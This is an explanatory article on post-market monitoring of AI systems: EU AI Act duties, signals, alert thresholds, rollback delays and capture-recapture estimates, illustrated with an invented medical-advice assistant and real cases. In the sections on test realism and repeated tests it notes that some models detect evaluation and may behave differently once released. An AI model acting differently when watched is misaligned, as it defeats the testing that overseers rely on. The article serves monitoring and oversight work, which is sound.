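# Post-market monitoring of AI systems: thresholds, paging, rollback and retained evidence

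## What post-market monitoring has to answer

Post-market monitoring is what the maker or user of an AI system does after release to detect and respond to harm or failure. It involves counting things such as complaints or suspect answers, comparing the counts with their normal level, alerting someone when the counts move too far from it, and restricting or repairing the system if necessary. The term comes from product law. Engineers more often say "post-deployment monitoring" and mean much the same thing.

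Post-market monitoring is older than AI. Between 1957 and 1961 manufacturers sold thalidomide as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. Thousands of children had severe limb defects before the makers withdrew it. In 1964 Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme, through which doctors report suspected side effects, and other countries built similar systems. These systems are needed partly because trials are too small to rule out rare harms. If a trial of *n* patients shows no case of a side effect, the true rate may still be as high as about 3/*n* (the "rule of three", at 95% confidence). A trial of 3,000 patients with no cases therefore cannot rule out a harm that affects 1 person in 1,000, which is 1,000 people among a million users. Medical device makers later took on similar duties. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires each manufacturer to run a surveillance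 system under a written plan, and the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, adopted much of that regulation's vocabulary.

Monitoring at software companies has a different origin. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) traces it to DevOps, the practice of combining software development with day-to-day operation and automating the checks in between. Developers were converging on DevOps by 2008, and MLOps later applied the same idea to machine learning. Operations teams also respond faster than drug regulators, who may weigh a signal for months. A large web service expects an engineer to answer an alarm within minutes and restore the previous version within the hour. Rao and colleagues judge that the inherited tools cover only a small part of what advanced AI systems need.

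### An invented assistant, and why testing it is not enough

The numbers from here on come from one invented example. A company runs a general-purpose assistant that handles 1,000,000 conversations a day. The assistant gives dangerous medical advice, such as a wrong dose, in 2 of every 10,000 conversations. A faulty update then raises the rate to 6 in 10,000. A classifier, a second program that reads every conversation and flags suspect ones, catches 90% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others.

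| Conversations per day | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 200 | 600 |
| Dangerous and flagged | 180 | 540 |
| Dangerous and missed | 20 | 60 |
| Harmless but flagged | 4,999 | 4,997 |
| All flags | 5,179 | 5,537 |

The update triples the harm but raises the total number of flags by only about 7%. It adds 400 dangerous conversations a day, or nearly 17 an hour on average.

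Tests before release might have caught the fault. Suppose the company had tried the new version on 5,000 realistic conversations, with graders who never miss a dangerous answer. A sound version would produce about 1 such answer on average, and the faulty one about 3. If the company blocked any version that produced 3 or more, it would still release the faulty version about 42% of the time and would block a sound one about 8% of the time. With 100,000 conversations, the expected counts would be 20 and 60, far enough apart to distinguish the two versions reliably, and automated testing makes a test of that size feasible.

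Whether test conversations resemble real ones is a harder problem than how many there are. Rao and colleagues point out that evaluations before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which lack the variety of real use, and that a model may answer the same input differently at different times. The servers, tools and filters around the model add other failures. Some models can also detect when they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently once released. A test of 100,000 short, well-phrased medical questions may be a poor guide to how a model responds when a user mentions a symptom in passing, forty messages into a conversation about something else.

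### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act places the main duty on the provider. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, reproduces the definitions of provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, for money or free of charge. A deployer is an organisation or person using a system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The company behind the invented assistant is a provider, and a clinic whose staff use it to answer patients' questions is a deployer.

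*Article 3*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Act's definitions, defines a post-market monitoring system as all the activities by which providers collect and review experience with their systems to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to set up and document a post-market monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks. The system must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" performance data throughout the AI system's lifetime, so that the provider can judge whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the analysis must cover interactions with other AI systems. The data may come from deployers or other sources, but law-enforcement deployers need not hand over sensitive operational data. The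 monitoring system must be based on a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation.

The required contents of the plan are less clear than they were meant to be by now. The original Article 72 required the Commission to adopt an implementing act by 2 February 2026, with a binding template and a list of required elements. Less than three months before that date, the Commission proposed to drop the harmonised plan. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, instead requires the Commission to issue guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. Its preamble describes the template as voluntary, so that providers are free to fit monitoring to their own organisation. However, paragraph 4 of the Article still contains the words "using the template", as if the template were obligatory there. That paragraph lets providers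 whose products already have a monitoring plan under other EU law, such as medical devices, build the AI elements into that plan if the protection is equivalent. Certain systems of financial institutions have the same option.

The same amendment delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. They now start to apply on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for products under the laws listed in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both new dates. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that Annex III covers areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, while Annex I concerns AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one. Providers under Annex III will therefore have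 three months between the deadline for the guidance and the start of their duties.

The monitoring duty in Article 72 is best read as having no practical effect until the first three sections of Chapter III apply. The amendment postpones only those sections, and Article 72 is in Chapter IX, so formally the duty has applied since the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections contain the rules that make a system high-risk and the requirements the provider is supposed to check it against.

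The Act applies to a high-risk system lawfully put on the market before the relevant date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Further units of the same type and model share this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. These rules probably don't cover the invented assistant, since a general assistant is in neither annex, though a version that its provider sold for diagnosis could count as a medical device. The provider has the same practical problem whether or not the rules apply.

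### Five questions and a chain of delays

Article 72 requires a plan but doesn't specify thresholds, who must respond or how quickly. There is some evidence that practitioners lack these too. It comes from AI 800-4, a study that Rao and colleagues prepared for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published it in March 2026. They started with 23 papers, held three workshops in April and May 2025, and reached 87 papers by following up citations and participants' suggestions. About 200 outside experts from universities and industry took part, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks and excerpts from the papers by theme.

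The method is limited because the hosts worked from notes rather than recordings, the quotations are anonymous, and two of the workshops were by invitation. The study is good evidence of the concerns of people who work on monitoring, but it doesn't show how common each concern is. It uses "monitoring" to mean any kind of measurement, a broader sense than the Act's, and divides it into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Workshop participants focused more on human factors than the papers did, and less on security. Overall, the study found that people in the field agree monitoring is needed, but that methods, good practice and even vocabulary are still immature.

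In practice, an organisation has to answer five questions: which risks it tracks, what reading triggers action, who responds, how the system returns to a safe state, and what evidence remains afterwards. The workshop remarks touch on all five.

One participant found it "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." The company in the example has chosen dangerous medical advice as the risk to monitor. That choice leaves out bad legal advice and users who come to depend on the assistant. Participants also asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted thresholds for how far a system could deviate from them before a review or correction. The company knows its baseline is 5,179 flags a day, but it still has to decide whether 5,537 calls for any action.

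Another participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" A related remark was that guidance on responding to incidents was lacking, and that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". A team can have a well-chosen indicator, a sound threshold and a reliable alarm and still not know who can act on an anomaly or what the plan is.

A participant who wanted models' behaviour to be easier to explain asked whether there was "some way to backtrack" once harm arises. There may not be for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, and participants called them "impossible to retract". The invented assistant runs on the company's own servers, so the company can return to the earlier version if someone has kept it working. For evidence, Rao and colleagues describe logs scattered across distributed infrastructure and a conflict between inspecting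 those logs and protecting users' privacy. How long an organisation must keep the logs is a separate legal matter.

The five questions also describe a sequence in time. A signal appears, it crosses a threshold, the alert reaches a responder, someone with authority takes a decision, an action changes the live system, and a record of all this remains. Each link takes time, and the total delay is the sum:

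*total delay = signal + threshold + responder + decision + action + record*

For the assistant's users the clock stops at the action. An investigator or a regulator has to wait for the record as well.

Suppose the faulty update goes live at midnight and the company counts flags once a day, so the signal takes 24 hours to arrive. Comparing it with the threshold takes another hour, reaching an engineer takes half an hour, finding a manager authorized to withdraw the update takes 6 hours, and withdrawing it takes half an hour. The total is 32 hours. At nearly 17 extra dangerous conversations an hour, that means about 533 extra dangerous conversations.

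The sum helps in deciding where to spend effort. Reaching the engineer in 15 minutes instead of 30 would avoid about 4 of those conversations. Giving the engineer the authority to withdraw the update would avoid about 92, if the decision then took only half an hour. Counting flags every hour could reveal the problem up to 23 hours sooner and avoid up to about 380 conversations. But an hour brings only a few hundred flags, perhaps too few to tell a bad update from an ordinary fluctuation, and a company that acts on fluctuations will often withdraw sound updates. An automatic restriction would remove the delays from reaching a responder and making a decision, but it too would sometimes act on a false alarm.

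All these figures assume that every link exists. If nobody has settled who may withdraw an update, the decision can be delayed indefinitely, and the extra 400 dangerous conversations a day continue until someone with enough authority happens to step in.

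## Which risks are tracked, and which signals reveal them

The provider of the hypothetical assistant will rarely learn that somebody took a double dose on the assistant's advice, so it has to count something it can see, such as flagged conversations, as a proxy for the harm. The choice of proxy determines whether a signal appears at all and how early it can appear. Providers usually record this choice in a risk register.

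Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, a NIST guide, describe the register as the ordinary means of passing information about risks up to senior managers, who set priorities and give each risk an owner. A spreadsheet will do. They add that an organisation starting from nothing shouldn't wait for a finished register before it deals with obvious problems. Their subject is cybersecurity, but the format carries over. For monitoring, each line needs six entries, and the assistant's line for medical advice might look like this:

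| Entry | Dangerous medical advice |
|---|---|
| Harm | A user follows a wrong dose or other dangerous advice and is injured |
| Indicator | (a) Flagged conversations per day; (b) dangerous conversations that clinicians confirm among 200 randomly chosen flags per day |
| Data source | (a) The classifier's log; (b) the clinicians' review sheet |
| Baseline | (a) 5,179; (b) about 7 |
| Known blind spot | The 10% of dangerous conversations that the classifier misses; danger that depends on facts the user never typed |
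| Owner | The head of medical safety |

The second indicator is needed because the first hardly responds to the faulty update. The flags include about 5,000 harmless conversations, which far outnumber the dangerous ones. If clinicians read 200 of the flagged conversations each day, they would confirm about 7 as dangerous on a normal day and about 20 after the update. At three minutes per conversation, the reading would take ten hours of clinicians' time a day.

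Companies also need to specify the conditions under which a baseline holds. The baseline of 5,179 flags is for 1,000,000 conversations, so on a quiet Sunday with 700,000 conversations, about 3,625 flags would be normal. A company that compared Sunday's count with the weekday baseline could miss a bad update.

The blind spot is the entry people are most likely to leave empty. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops mentioned the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data is easy to get. Classifier flags are one example of such data. The 10% miss rate is assumed in this example, but a real company would have to estimate it.

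### Checking the register for gaps

One line is too few, and checking it against the six NIST categories is a quick way to find what is missing. Functionality monitoring covers whether the system still works as intended, and the medical line belongs there. Operational monitoring covers infrastructure problems, such as slow replies, failed requests or a server running the wrong version. Human factors monitoring covers how people and the system interact, so a line about users coming to depend on the assistant would go here. Security monitoring covers attacks and misuse, such as users tricking the assistant into ignoring its restrictions.

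The other two categories are compliance (adherence to laws, standards and internal rules) and large-scale impacts (wide effects on society). For compliance, the company might track breaches of its own terms of service, which one workshop participant thought many organisations weren't monitoring. For large-scale impacts, it might ask whether people are putting off visits to the doctor. That effect could be spread so thinly over thousands of users that no single conversation would show it, and the company may have no usable indicator. It should still include the line and leave the indicator blank, so that managers know about the gap.

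The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. Poor medical advice could also count as a human factors problem, since that category includes output quality. The categories also don't rank risks. A risk register may cover all six categories and still have a bad indicator for each.

### What each signal can and cannot detect

Six kinds of signal are available for the medical line. The delays below are rough figures for a service like the assistant.

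| Signal | What it detects | How late | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic classifiers | Known kinds of bad answer, across all conversations | Seconds to hours | Unfamiliar harms; danger that the text doesn't show |
| Repeated tests on the live system | Worse answers to a fixed set of questions | Until the next run | Faults in a small share of requests; uses outside the test |
| User complaints | Problems that users notice, including unforeseen ones | Days to weeks | Harm that users don't recognise or don't report |
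| Samples reviewed by people | Subtle errors, including the classifier's own | Days | Rare harms, unless the sample is huge |
| Outcome data | Actual injury or loss | Weeks to years | Injuries that nobody can link to a conversation |
| Outside reports | Faults that the company overlooked | Weeks to months | Anything that no researcher, journalist or regulator examines |

Large providers run classifiers in layers. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes fast filters that screen inputs and outputs as they pass, slower and more expensive classifiers that examine flagged conversations afterwards, and periodic reviews of whole logs for patterns that don't show up in any single conversation. The layers reduce misses, but they all rely on the same text. If a user doesn't mention her kidney disease, no layer can detect that a dose is dangerous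 for her. A 2025 study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, cited in the same paper, found that people rather than automated monitors had reported 38.3% of incidents.

Repeated tests are useful because their right answers are already known. The company can put the same 500 medical questions to the live assistant every hour and compare the scores. But recent models often detect that they are being tested, which makes the scores a weaker guide to ordinary use.

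Complaints can reveal problems nobody thought to test for, but few harmed people complain. Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011), in *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, studied reporting in 14 Dutch hospitals. Nurses and doctors had reviewed 5,375 patient records and found 498 adverse events, which are injuries caused by care rather than by illness. The researchers searched the hospitals' formal and informal complaints, legal claims and staff incident reports for these events and found 18 of them (3.6%). They had expected serious events to be reported more often but found no statistically significant difference in severity, though with only 18 reported events the study had little chance of detecting one.

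The comparison with hospital patients gives a rough sense of scale for chatbot users. If users reported 3.6% of dangerous conversations, the faulty update would add about 14 complaints a day to the company's other complaints. The real number could well be lower, because a user who doesn't know the right dose has less reason to complain than a patient who wakes up from the wrong operation.

The Dutch reviewers made their findings by reading records whether or not anyone had complained. This works poorly for rare harms in a large service. The classifier normally misses 20 dangerous conversations a day among about 995,000 that it doesn't flag, so a reviewer would have to read roughly 50,000 unflagged conversations to find one. After the update, the figure would be about 17,000. The company could reduce the work by sampling only medical conversations, if it can identify them reliably.

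Outcome data and outside scrutiny can show that a system performs worse than it appears to. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, an external validation at a large academic centre found that the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. A hospital that tracked only the number of alerts would not have detected the missed cases. Public databases of AI incidents also collect some outside reports, from the press and from anyone who submits one, but their coverage depends heavily on what becomes news.

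Many failures produce no alarm. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classes 19 of 36 verifiable public AI incidents as silent. Infrastructure failures took minutes or hours to detect, since they tend to trigger ordinary error alerts, while the slowest class took months. All 36 incidents involved documented harm, so they can't show what share of all failures is silent.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Outcome data would settle most arguments about whether a system is safe, but it is the hardest signal to get. Rao and colleagues report that the verified answers needed to check a system in live use often arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive. Someone who follows an AI assistant's advice may fall ill a week later, and the hospital that treats them has no reason to tell the company that runs the assistant.

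In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists advises British hospital departments to list their AI devices, decide what to monitor, set up data collection and act when problems arise. Departments should monitor whether staff use each device as intended (people), whether it processes all the relevant images promptly (process), and whether its findings are accurate (product). To judge accuracy, they should ideally compare the device's findings with pathology results or the patient's final outcome. Where those aren't available, they may have to use the radiologist's report or a follow-up scan.

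Full audits are slow, so the College suggests watching proxies between them, such as turnaround time, the share of scans that the AI flags, or how often the AI and the radiologists disagree. In the College's example, the disagreement rate for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits. The department would then review the affected cases and watch all pneumothorax detections more closely until it understood the cause. It may not need to establish who was right in every case to detect a change, provided it applies the same method each time.

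A proxy can work very well. At one breast-screening site, the share of studies the AI flagged for recall tripled to nearly half after a routine upgrade to the mammography software, so staff could see the problem without waiting to learn who had cancer. The AI hadn't changed, but the upgrade had altered the contrast and processing of the images. A new threshold for the new software version brought the rate back to normal.

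Another case from the College involved an update to the AI itself, a tool that measures lung nodules. The old and new versions found different numbers of nodules in 80% of the scans that both had analysed. In about 20% of patients, their size measurements differed enough to change the follow-up. The comparison shows that the output changed, but not which version was right.

Proxies can also stay stable while care gets worse, and *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* warns that indirect monitoring may miss clinically important changes. If an AI misses more cancers but also flags more healthy patients, its total number of flags may hardly change. If radiologists start deferring to the AI, they disagree with it less often and the system seems to improve. The College's "shadow mode", in which the AI runs but clinicians can't see its results, is one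 protection. It lets monitoring teams compare the AI's results with human judgements it hasn't influenced, but only before the tool goes live.

### Warnings that change the outcome

Outcomes don't always show whether a warning was correct, because a useful warning may prevent the event it predicts. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the patient's blood pressure stays stable, the warning is counted as a false positive.

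Suppose the model warns about 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. If treatment prevents deterioration in 45 of them, only 15 deteriorate, so only 15% of the warnings appear correct, although 60% were. If the treatment had no effect, the measured share would be 60%.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, used a published hospital model to simulate how acting on a model's warnings affects its measured accuracy. They did not change the model's predictions, but assumed that doctors treated more of the patients it flagged and that treatment prevented some of the bad outcomes. Measured accuracy dropped sharply as treatment became more common and more effective. In further simulations, the warnings raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points. Measured sensitivity, the share of real cases that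 the model catches, was then about 40% below its true value, and the measured share of correct warnings was about 65% below its true value. A hospital that relied on those figures might abandon a model that was helping patients.

A harmful model can also look accurate. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that denies a scarce machine, which oxygenates blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival chance below 10%. Those patients then die more often, and a model retrained on the new data predicts even worse survival for similar patients. Its record looks excellent because patients who are denied the machine tend to die, as predicted.

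One remedy is for a hospital to withhold the warnings for randomly chosen patients and score the model on those patients. This gives a clean measurement but may deprive them of help. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many bad outcomes the extra treatment prevented and add them back. This recovered the true performance in their simulations, but it requires a sound estimate of the treatment's effect and so far works only for yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient or hospital visit.

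If the model influences doctors only through its warnings, it can't have changed the outcome for patients who received none. The rate of bad outcomes among those patients is therefore still a fair guide to what the model misses. Similarly, if the assistant's provider attached a caution to every flagged answer, fewer users would come to harm after those answers, and the flags would look less accurate. The provider would then learn more from injuries that followed unflagged answers.

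### What the provider cannot see

The evidence may also exist but be held by another organisation. A clinic that uses the assistant knows which answers its staff sent to patients, which they corrected and what happened next. The provider sees at most the conversations. Rao and colleagues cite the point that a developer doesn't know how customers use its model unless the customers monitor that use and report back. Logs may contain personal data that a customer can't lawfully share without consent, and a provider's privacy commitments to business customers may also prevent sharing. Customers also lack some of the evidence, for instance when employees ask an AI service work questions through personal accounts.

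A hypothetical case from the Royal College of Radiologists shows how much can depend on the deployer. A hospital uses an AI tool to move abnormal head scans to the top of the radiologist's list, but the tool is not approved for children. A child with bleeding inside the skull waits several hours for a report. The radiographer had noticed the abnormality but said nothing, assuming that the tool would flag it. The supplier's performance figures would show no error, because the tool was never meant to assess that scan. The hospital can find and fix the fault, and in the example it moves all children's head scans to the top of the list.

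The hospital's view is also partial because it sees only its own patients. Similar delays at three hospitals look like isolated mistakes until somebody compares them. The College therefore tells departments to ask suppliers whether they collate incidents from all their sites and report back to customers. Where a separate company runs the platform that connects the AI to the hospital, the hospital, the AI supplier and the platform company also need to agree on who produces the monitoring data.

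### Anthropic's three bugs of August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how three bugs made answers from its Claude models worse during August and early September 2025. Anthropic took weeks to find the bugs, even though it had direct access to its own servers.

The first began on 5 August. Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of its Sonnet 4 model that could take in up to a million tokens, or word fragments, at once. Some ordinary requests, about 0.8% of all Sonnet 4 requests, went to those servers by mistake. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which unintentionally sent many more requests there. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%.

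By then there were two more bugs. On 25 August Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally made very unlikely tokens likely, so an answer to an English question might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or code might have obvious syntax errors. The third bug came from new code for selecting tokens, released on 25 or 26 August. Engineers believed this code had fixed the cause of an old problem, so they removed a workaround that had been in place since December 2024. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault, in which a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones. That fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it, and even on whether debugging tools were on.

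Anthropic reversed the faulty setting on 2 September and corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the first bug appeared. The routing fix reached all the company's own platforms by 16 September. Anthropic withdrew the token-selection code from one model on 4 September and from a second on 12 September, after users' reports about that model matched the same pattern. It also withdrew the code from Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although engineers couldn't reproduce the fault there.

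Before releasing changes, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and tried the changes on a small group. None of this caught the decline. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged response could still end in a correct answer, and partly because the evaluations were too noisy.

A fault that affects few requests can be hidden by chance variation in test scores. If a sound model scores 80% on a test of 1,000 questions, misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers the score to about 79.4%, even if every misrouted request gets a wrong answer. Chance alone can move the score by about 2.5 points in either direction. Misrouting 16% of requests would lower it to about 67%, which anyone would notice, but only if the test ran during the affected hours and its requests took the same route as real users' requests. Anthropic has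 since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems to catch errors of this kind.

Users began complaining in early August, but at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August. The reports also contradicted one another, because each bug had its own symptoms and affected different models and platforms at different rates. Routing was "sticky", so a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, while other users had no trouble. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests never exceeded 0.18%. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change, because it had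 no clear way to link reports to its recent changes.

Privacy controls further slowed the investigation by limiting when engineers could read users' conversations, particularly ones that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Engineers often couldn't examine the bad responses they needed in order to identify or reproduce a bug. Anthropic kept the controls and promised better tools for investigating feedback within those limits.

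This is a company's account of its own failure, and it omits the evaluation scores from those weeks. But its main admission is against the company's interest, and later events support it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three further faults in March and April 2026. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code. A bug then made the tool repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour. An instruction to write more briefly also made its code worse. Again the complaints were hard to distinguish from ordinary feedback, and neither the company's evaluations nor staff use of the product reproduced the problems at first. A broader set of evaluations later measured a 3% drop from the brevity instruction. These faults were in the product built around the model, so better tests of the model's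 servers would probably not have found them. Anthropic said users' reports allowed it to identify the problems.

### Estimating what nobody saw

When two signals each miss a lot, the overlap between them gives a rough estimate of how much both have missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals, and epidemiologists use it to count cases of disease.

Suppose the company looks at one rare type of dangerous answer, wrong doses for infants, over a month. Its monitors find 60 incidents, users report 40, and 24 are on both lists. Users therefore reported 24 of the 60 incidents that the monitors found, or 40%. If they also reported 40% of all incidents, their 40 reports imply a total of 100:

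*estimated total = monitors' count × users' count / overlap = 60 × 40 / 24 = 100*

The two lists contain 60 + 40 − 24 = 76 different incidents, so an estimated 24 incidents are on neither list. The overlap is also 24, but this is a coincidence. *An option for measuring maternal mortality in developing countries* uses the same formula to estimate deaths from reports by two networks of village informants.

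The estimate is rough because the counts are small. *Hepatitis A surveillance* gives a version that corrects for small counts, Chapman's formula, with a 95% confidence interval. Here it gives a total of about 99 incidents, with an interval from 81 to 117. Even if all the method's assumptions hold, the number of unseen incidents could therefore be anywhere from about 5 to 41.

The most important assumption is independence: an incident's presence on one list must not change its chance of being on the other. This often fails, because an incident that is obvious to a classifier tends to be obvious to a parent as well. Suppose the month really had 120 incidents, of which 40 were blatant, such as a dose ten times too high, and 80 were subtle:

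| | Blatant | Subtle | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Found by monitors | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Reported by users | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| On both lists | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| On neither list | 4 | 40 | 44 |

The company would see the same counts of 60, 40 and 24 and would again estimate 24 unseen incidents, but the true number is 44. If it could sort the incidents into blatant and subtle ones, it could apply the formula to each group and recover the correct totals of 40 and 80. Sorting would not help with incidents that neither channel could ever detect, because any number of them would leave the three counts unchanged.

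Dependence in the other direction makes the estimate too high, as *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains. If the assistant blocked some of the answers that its classifier flagged, users couldn't report those answers. If that cut the overlap from 24 to 12, the estimate would double to 200.

*Two-Source Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Incidence of Acute Flaccid Paralysis* notes that the incidents on both lists must also be real. If 10 of the monitors' 60 were false flags that no user had reported, the correct estimate would be 50 × 40 / 24, or about 83. Staff must match incidents correctly too. If they failed to recognise 4 of the 24 shared incidents as the same event, the estimate would rise to 120.

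In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested how reliably the method counts actions missing from every log when it is applied to AI agents, systems in which a model uses software tools to carry out tasks. In the main experiment, Theodoro repeatedly shut down the components that carried two of the logs and used a record of the system's final state as a third source. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs, with 23 other runs excluded for data problems. Without the third source, it did so in only 10 of the 277. The shutdowns hit both logs at once, so the logs tended to lose the same actions.

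A third source isn't always enough. In simulations, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the third source couldn't see. The interval then contained the true number only about 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before, and nothing else in the result revealed the error. The company would therefore have to judge independence from how its channels work, and choose a third one that fails for different reasons. Clinic staff who check the assistant's answers against a child's weight and medical record could find plausible but wrong doses that both the classifier and the parent would miss.

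## Setting the thresholds for intervention

Even with better signals, the company has to act before it is sure. Users would go on receiving wrong doses while it waited for proof that an update was faulty, but if it withdrew every update whose numbers looked odd, it would mostly withdraw sound ones. By setting a threshold, the company decides in advance how much doubt it will accept.

### The cost rule

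Suppose that withdrawing an update costs C, whether or not the update is faulty, and that leaving a faulty one running costs L. If the probability of a fault is *p*, leaving the update alone has an expected cost of *p* × L. Withdrawing it is cheaper when

*p × L > C, or p > C/L*

With C = 1 and L = 20, the company should withdraw an update once the probability of a fault exceeds 5%. At exactly 5%, 19 of every 20 withdrawals would remove a sound update, and the company would still break even.

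L should include only the harm that acting now would prevent, so it depends on when the next chance to act will come. A company that will look again in an hour risks about 17 extra dangerous conversations by waiting, while one that meets weekly risks 2,800. L should also be an average over all possible outcomes, including the worst. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, estimate risk as the probability of a violation times its average severity, and they note that with AI agents most failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic. A company that based L on the typical failure would set it far too low.

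Deciding who sets L is harder. The company bears most of C, through engineers' time, the delayed feature and the awkward announcement, while users and their families bear most of L. If the company counts only the 2 of the 20 units that would reach it as refunds or lawsuits, its threshold rises from 5% to 50%. This can happen without callousness, because the person filling in the number may have a precise figure for lost revenue but none for an injury. Users can also bear some of C, for instance if the update also corrected how the assistant handles allergies. It seems best for someone who doesn't answer for revenue, such as the head of medical safety who owns this line of the register, to set L and record whose losses it includes. The law sets some thresholds, mainly for reporting.

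Engineers can avoid part of the disagreement. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix compares a new version of its software with the old one. One measure is the delay between pressing play and the start of the film. Engineers may disagree about how bad an extra second is, and it is probably worse for a viewer whose connection is already slow, but they all agree that a longer delay is never better. If the new version's delays are at least as long at every point of the distribution, from the quickest starts to the slowest, its expected loss is at least as high under any loss function that never decreases as the delay grows. Engineers can therefore establish that a version is worse without agreeing on how much worse, though they still need C and L to decide how sure they must be before they withdraw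 it.

### Single flags and the daily count

In the example, the probability that one flagged conversation is dangerous is easy to confuse with the probability that the update is faulty.

On a normal day 180 of the 5,179 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of 3.5%. The value is this low because dangerous conversations are rare (a low base rate), not because the classifier is especially bad. Harmless conversations outnumber dangerous ones by about 5,000 to 1, so even a small error rate produces far more wrong flags than right ones. Even after the faulty update, the positive predictive value is only 9.8%, so a reviewer who opens ten flags has about a 36% chance of finding no dangerous conversations.

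The daily count is a much better guide to the update. If conversations are independent, a daily count of rare events has a standard deviation of about the square root of its average, here √5,179, or 72. The update adds 358 flags, which is five standard deviations. A sound version would produce such a count by chance on fewer than one day in a million. The company can therefore be nearly certain that something has changed, even though nine flags in ten are wrong.

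The clinicians' daily review of 200 flags gives almost as strong a signal from far less material. The rise from about 7 confirmed dangerous conversations to about 20 is 4.8 standard deviations. The review is also less prone to false alarms. A news story about a painkiller might prompt thousands of harmless questions and raise the number of flags, but it would lower the share that clinicians confirm.

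The cost rule applies to both probabilities, but the consequences to weigh are different. For one flagged conversation, the action might be to add a line advising the user to check the dose with a pharmacist. A probability of 3.5% may be enough to justify that line, since it does little harm if it turns out to be unnecessary, but 3.5% is far too low to justify suspending the user's account.

For the update, the company can convert its 5% threshold into a number of flags. Suppose that 1 update in 50 triples the rate of dangerous advice and the rest change nothing. The probability of a fault is then 2% before any data arrive, which is below the threshold, so the company may release. Bayes' rule puts the probability above 5% after about 5,370 flags in the first full day, and above 50% after about 5,414. A tenfold disagreement about L therefore moves the daily limit by only 44 flags.

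The same disagreement matters much more in the first hours. After three hours, a company with the 5% threshold would have caught this fault 63% of the time, but would also have withdrawn about 8% of sound updates. A company with the 50% threshold would have caught the fault 9% of the time and would hardly ever have withdrawn a sound update.

### How long detection takes

A common rule is to raise an alarm when a count exceeds its baseline by three standard deviations. The time this takes follows from three quantities: the normal rate of flags per conversation (0.005179), the extra rate after the fault (0.000358) and the number of conversations, *n*. The expected excess is 0.000358 × *n*, while the standard deviation is only √(0.005179 × *n*), so the excess eventually stands out. It reaches three standard deviations when

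*n = 9 × 0.005179 / 0.000358² ≈ 364,000*

On full traffic that takes about nine hours. If the company first gives the update to 5% of users, as many do to limit the harm, it takes about seven days.

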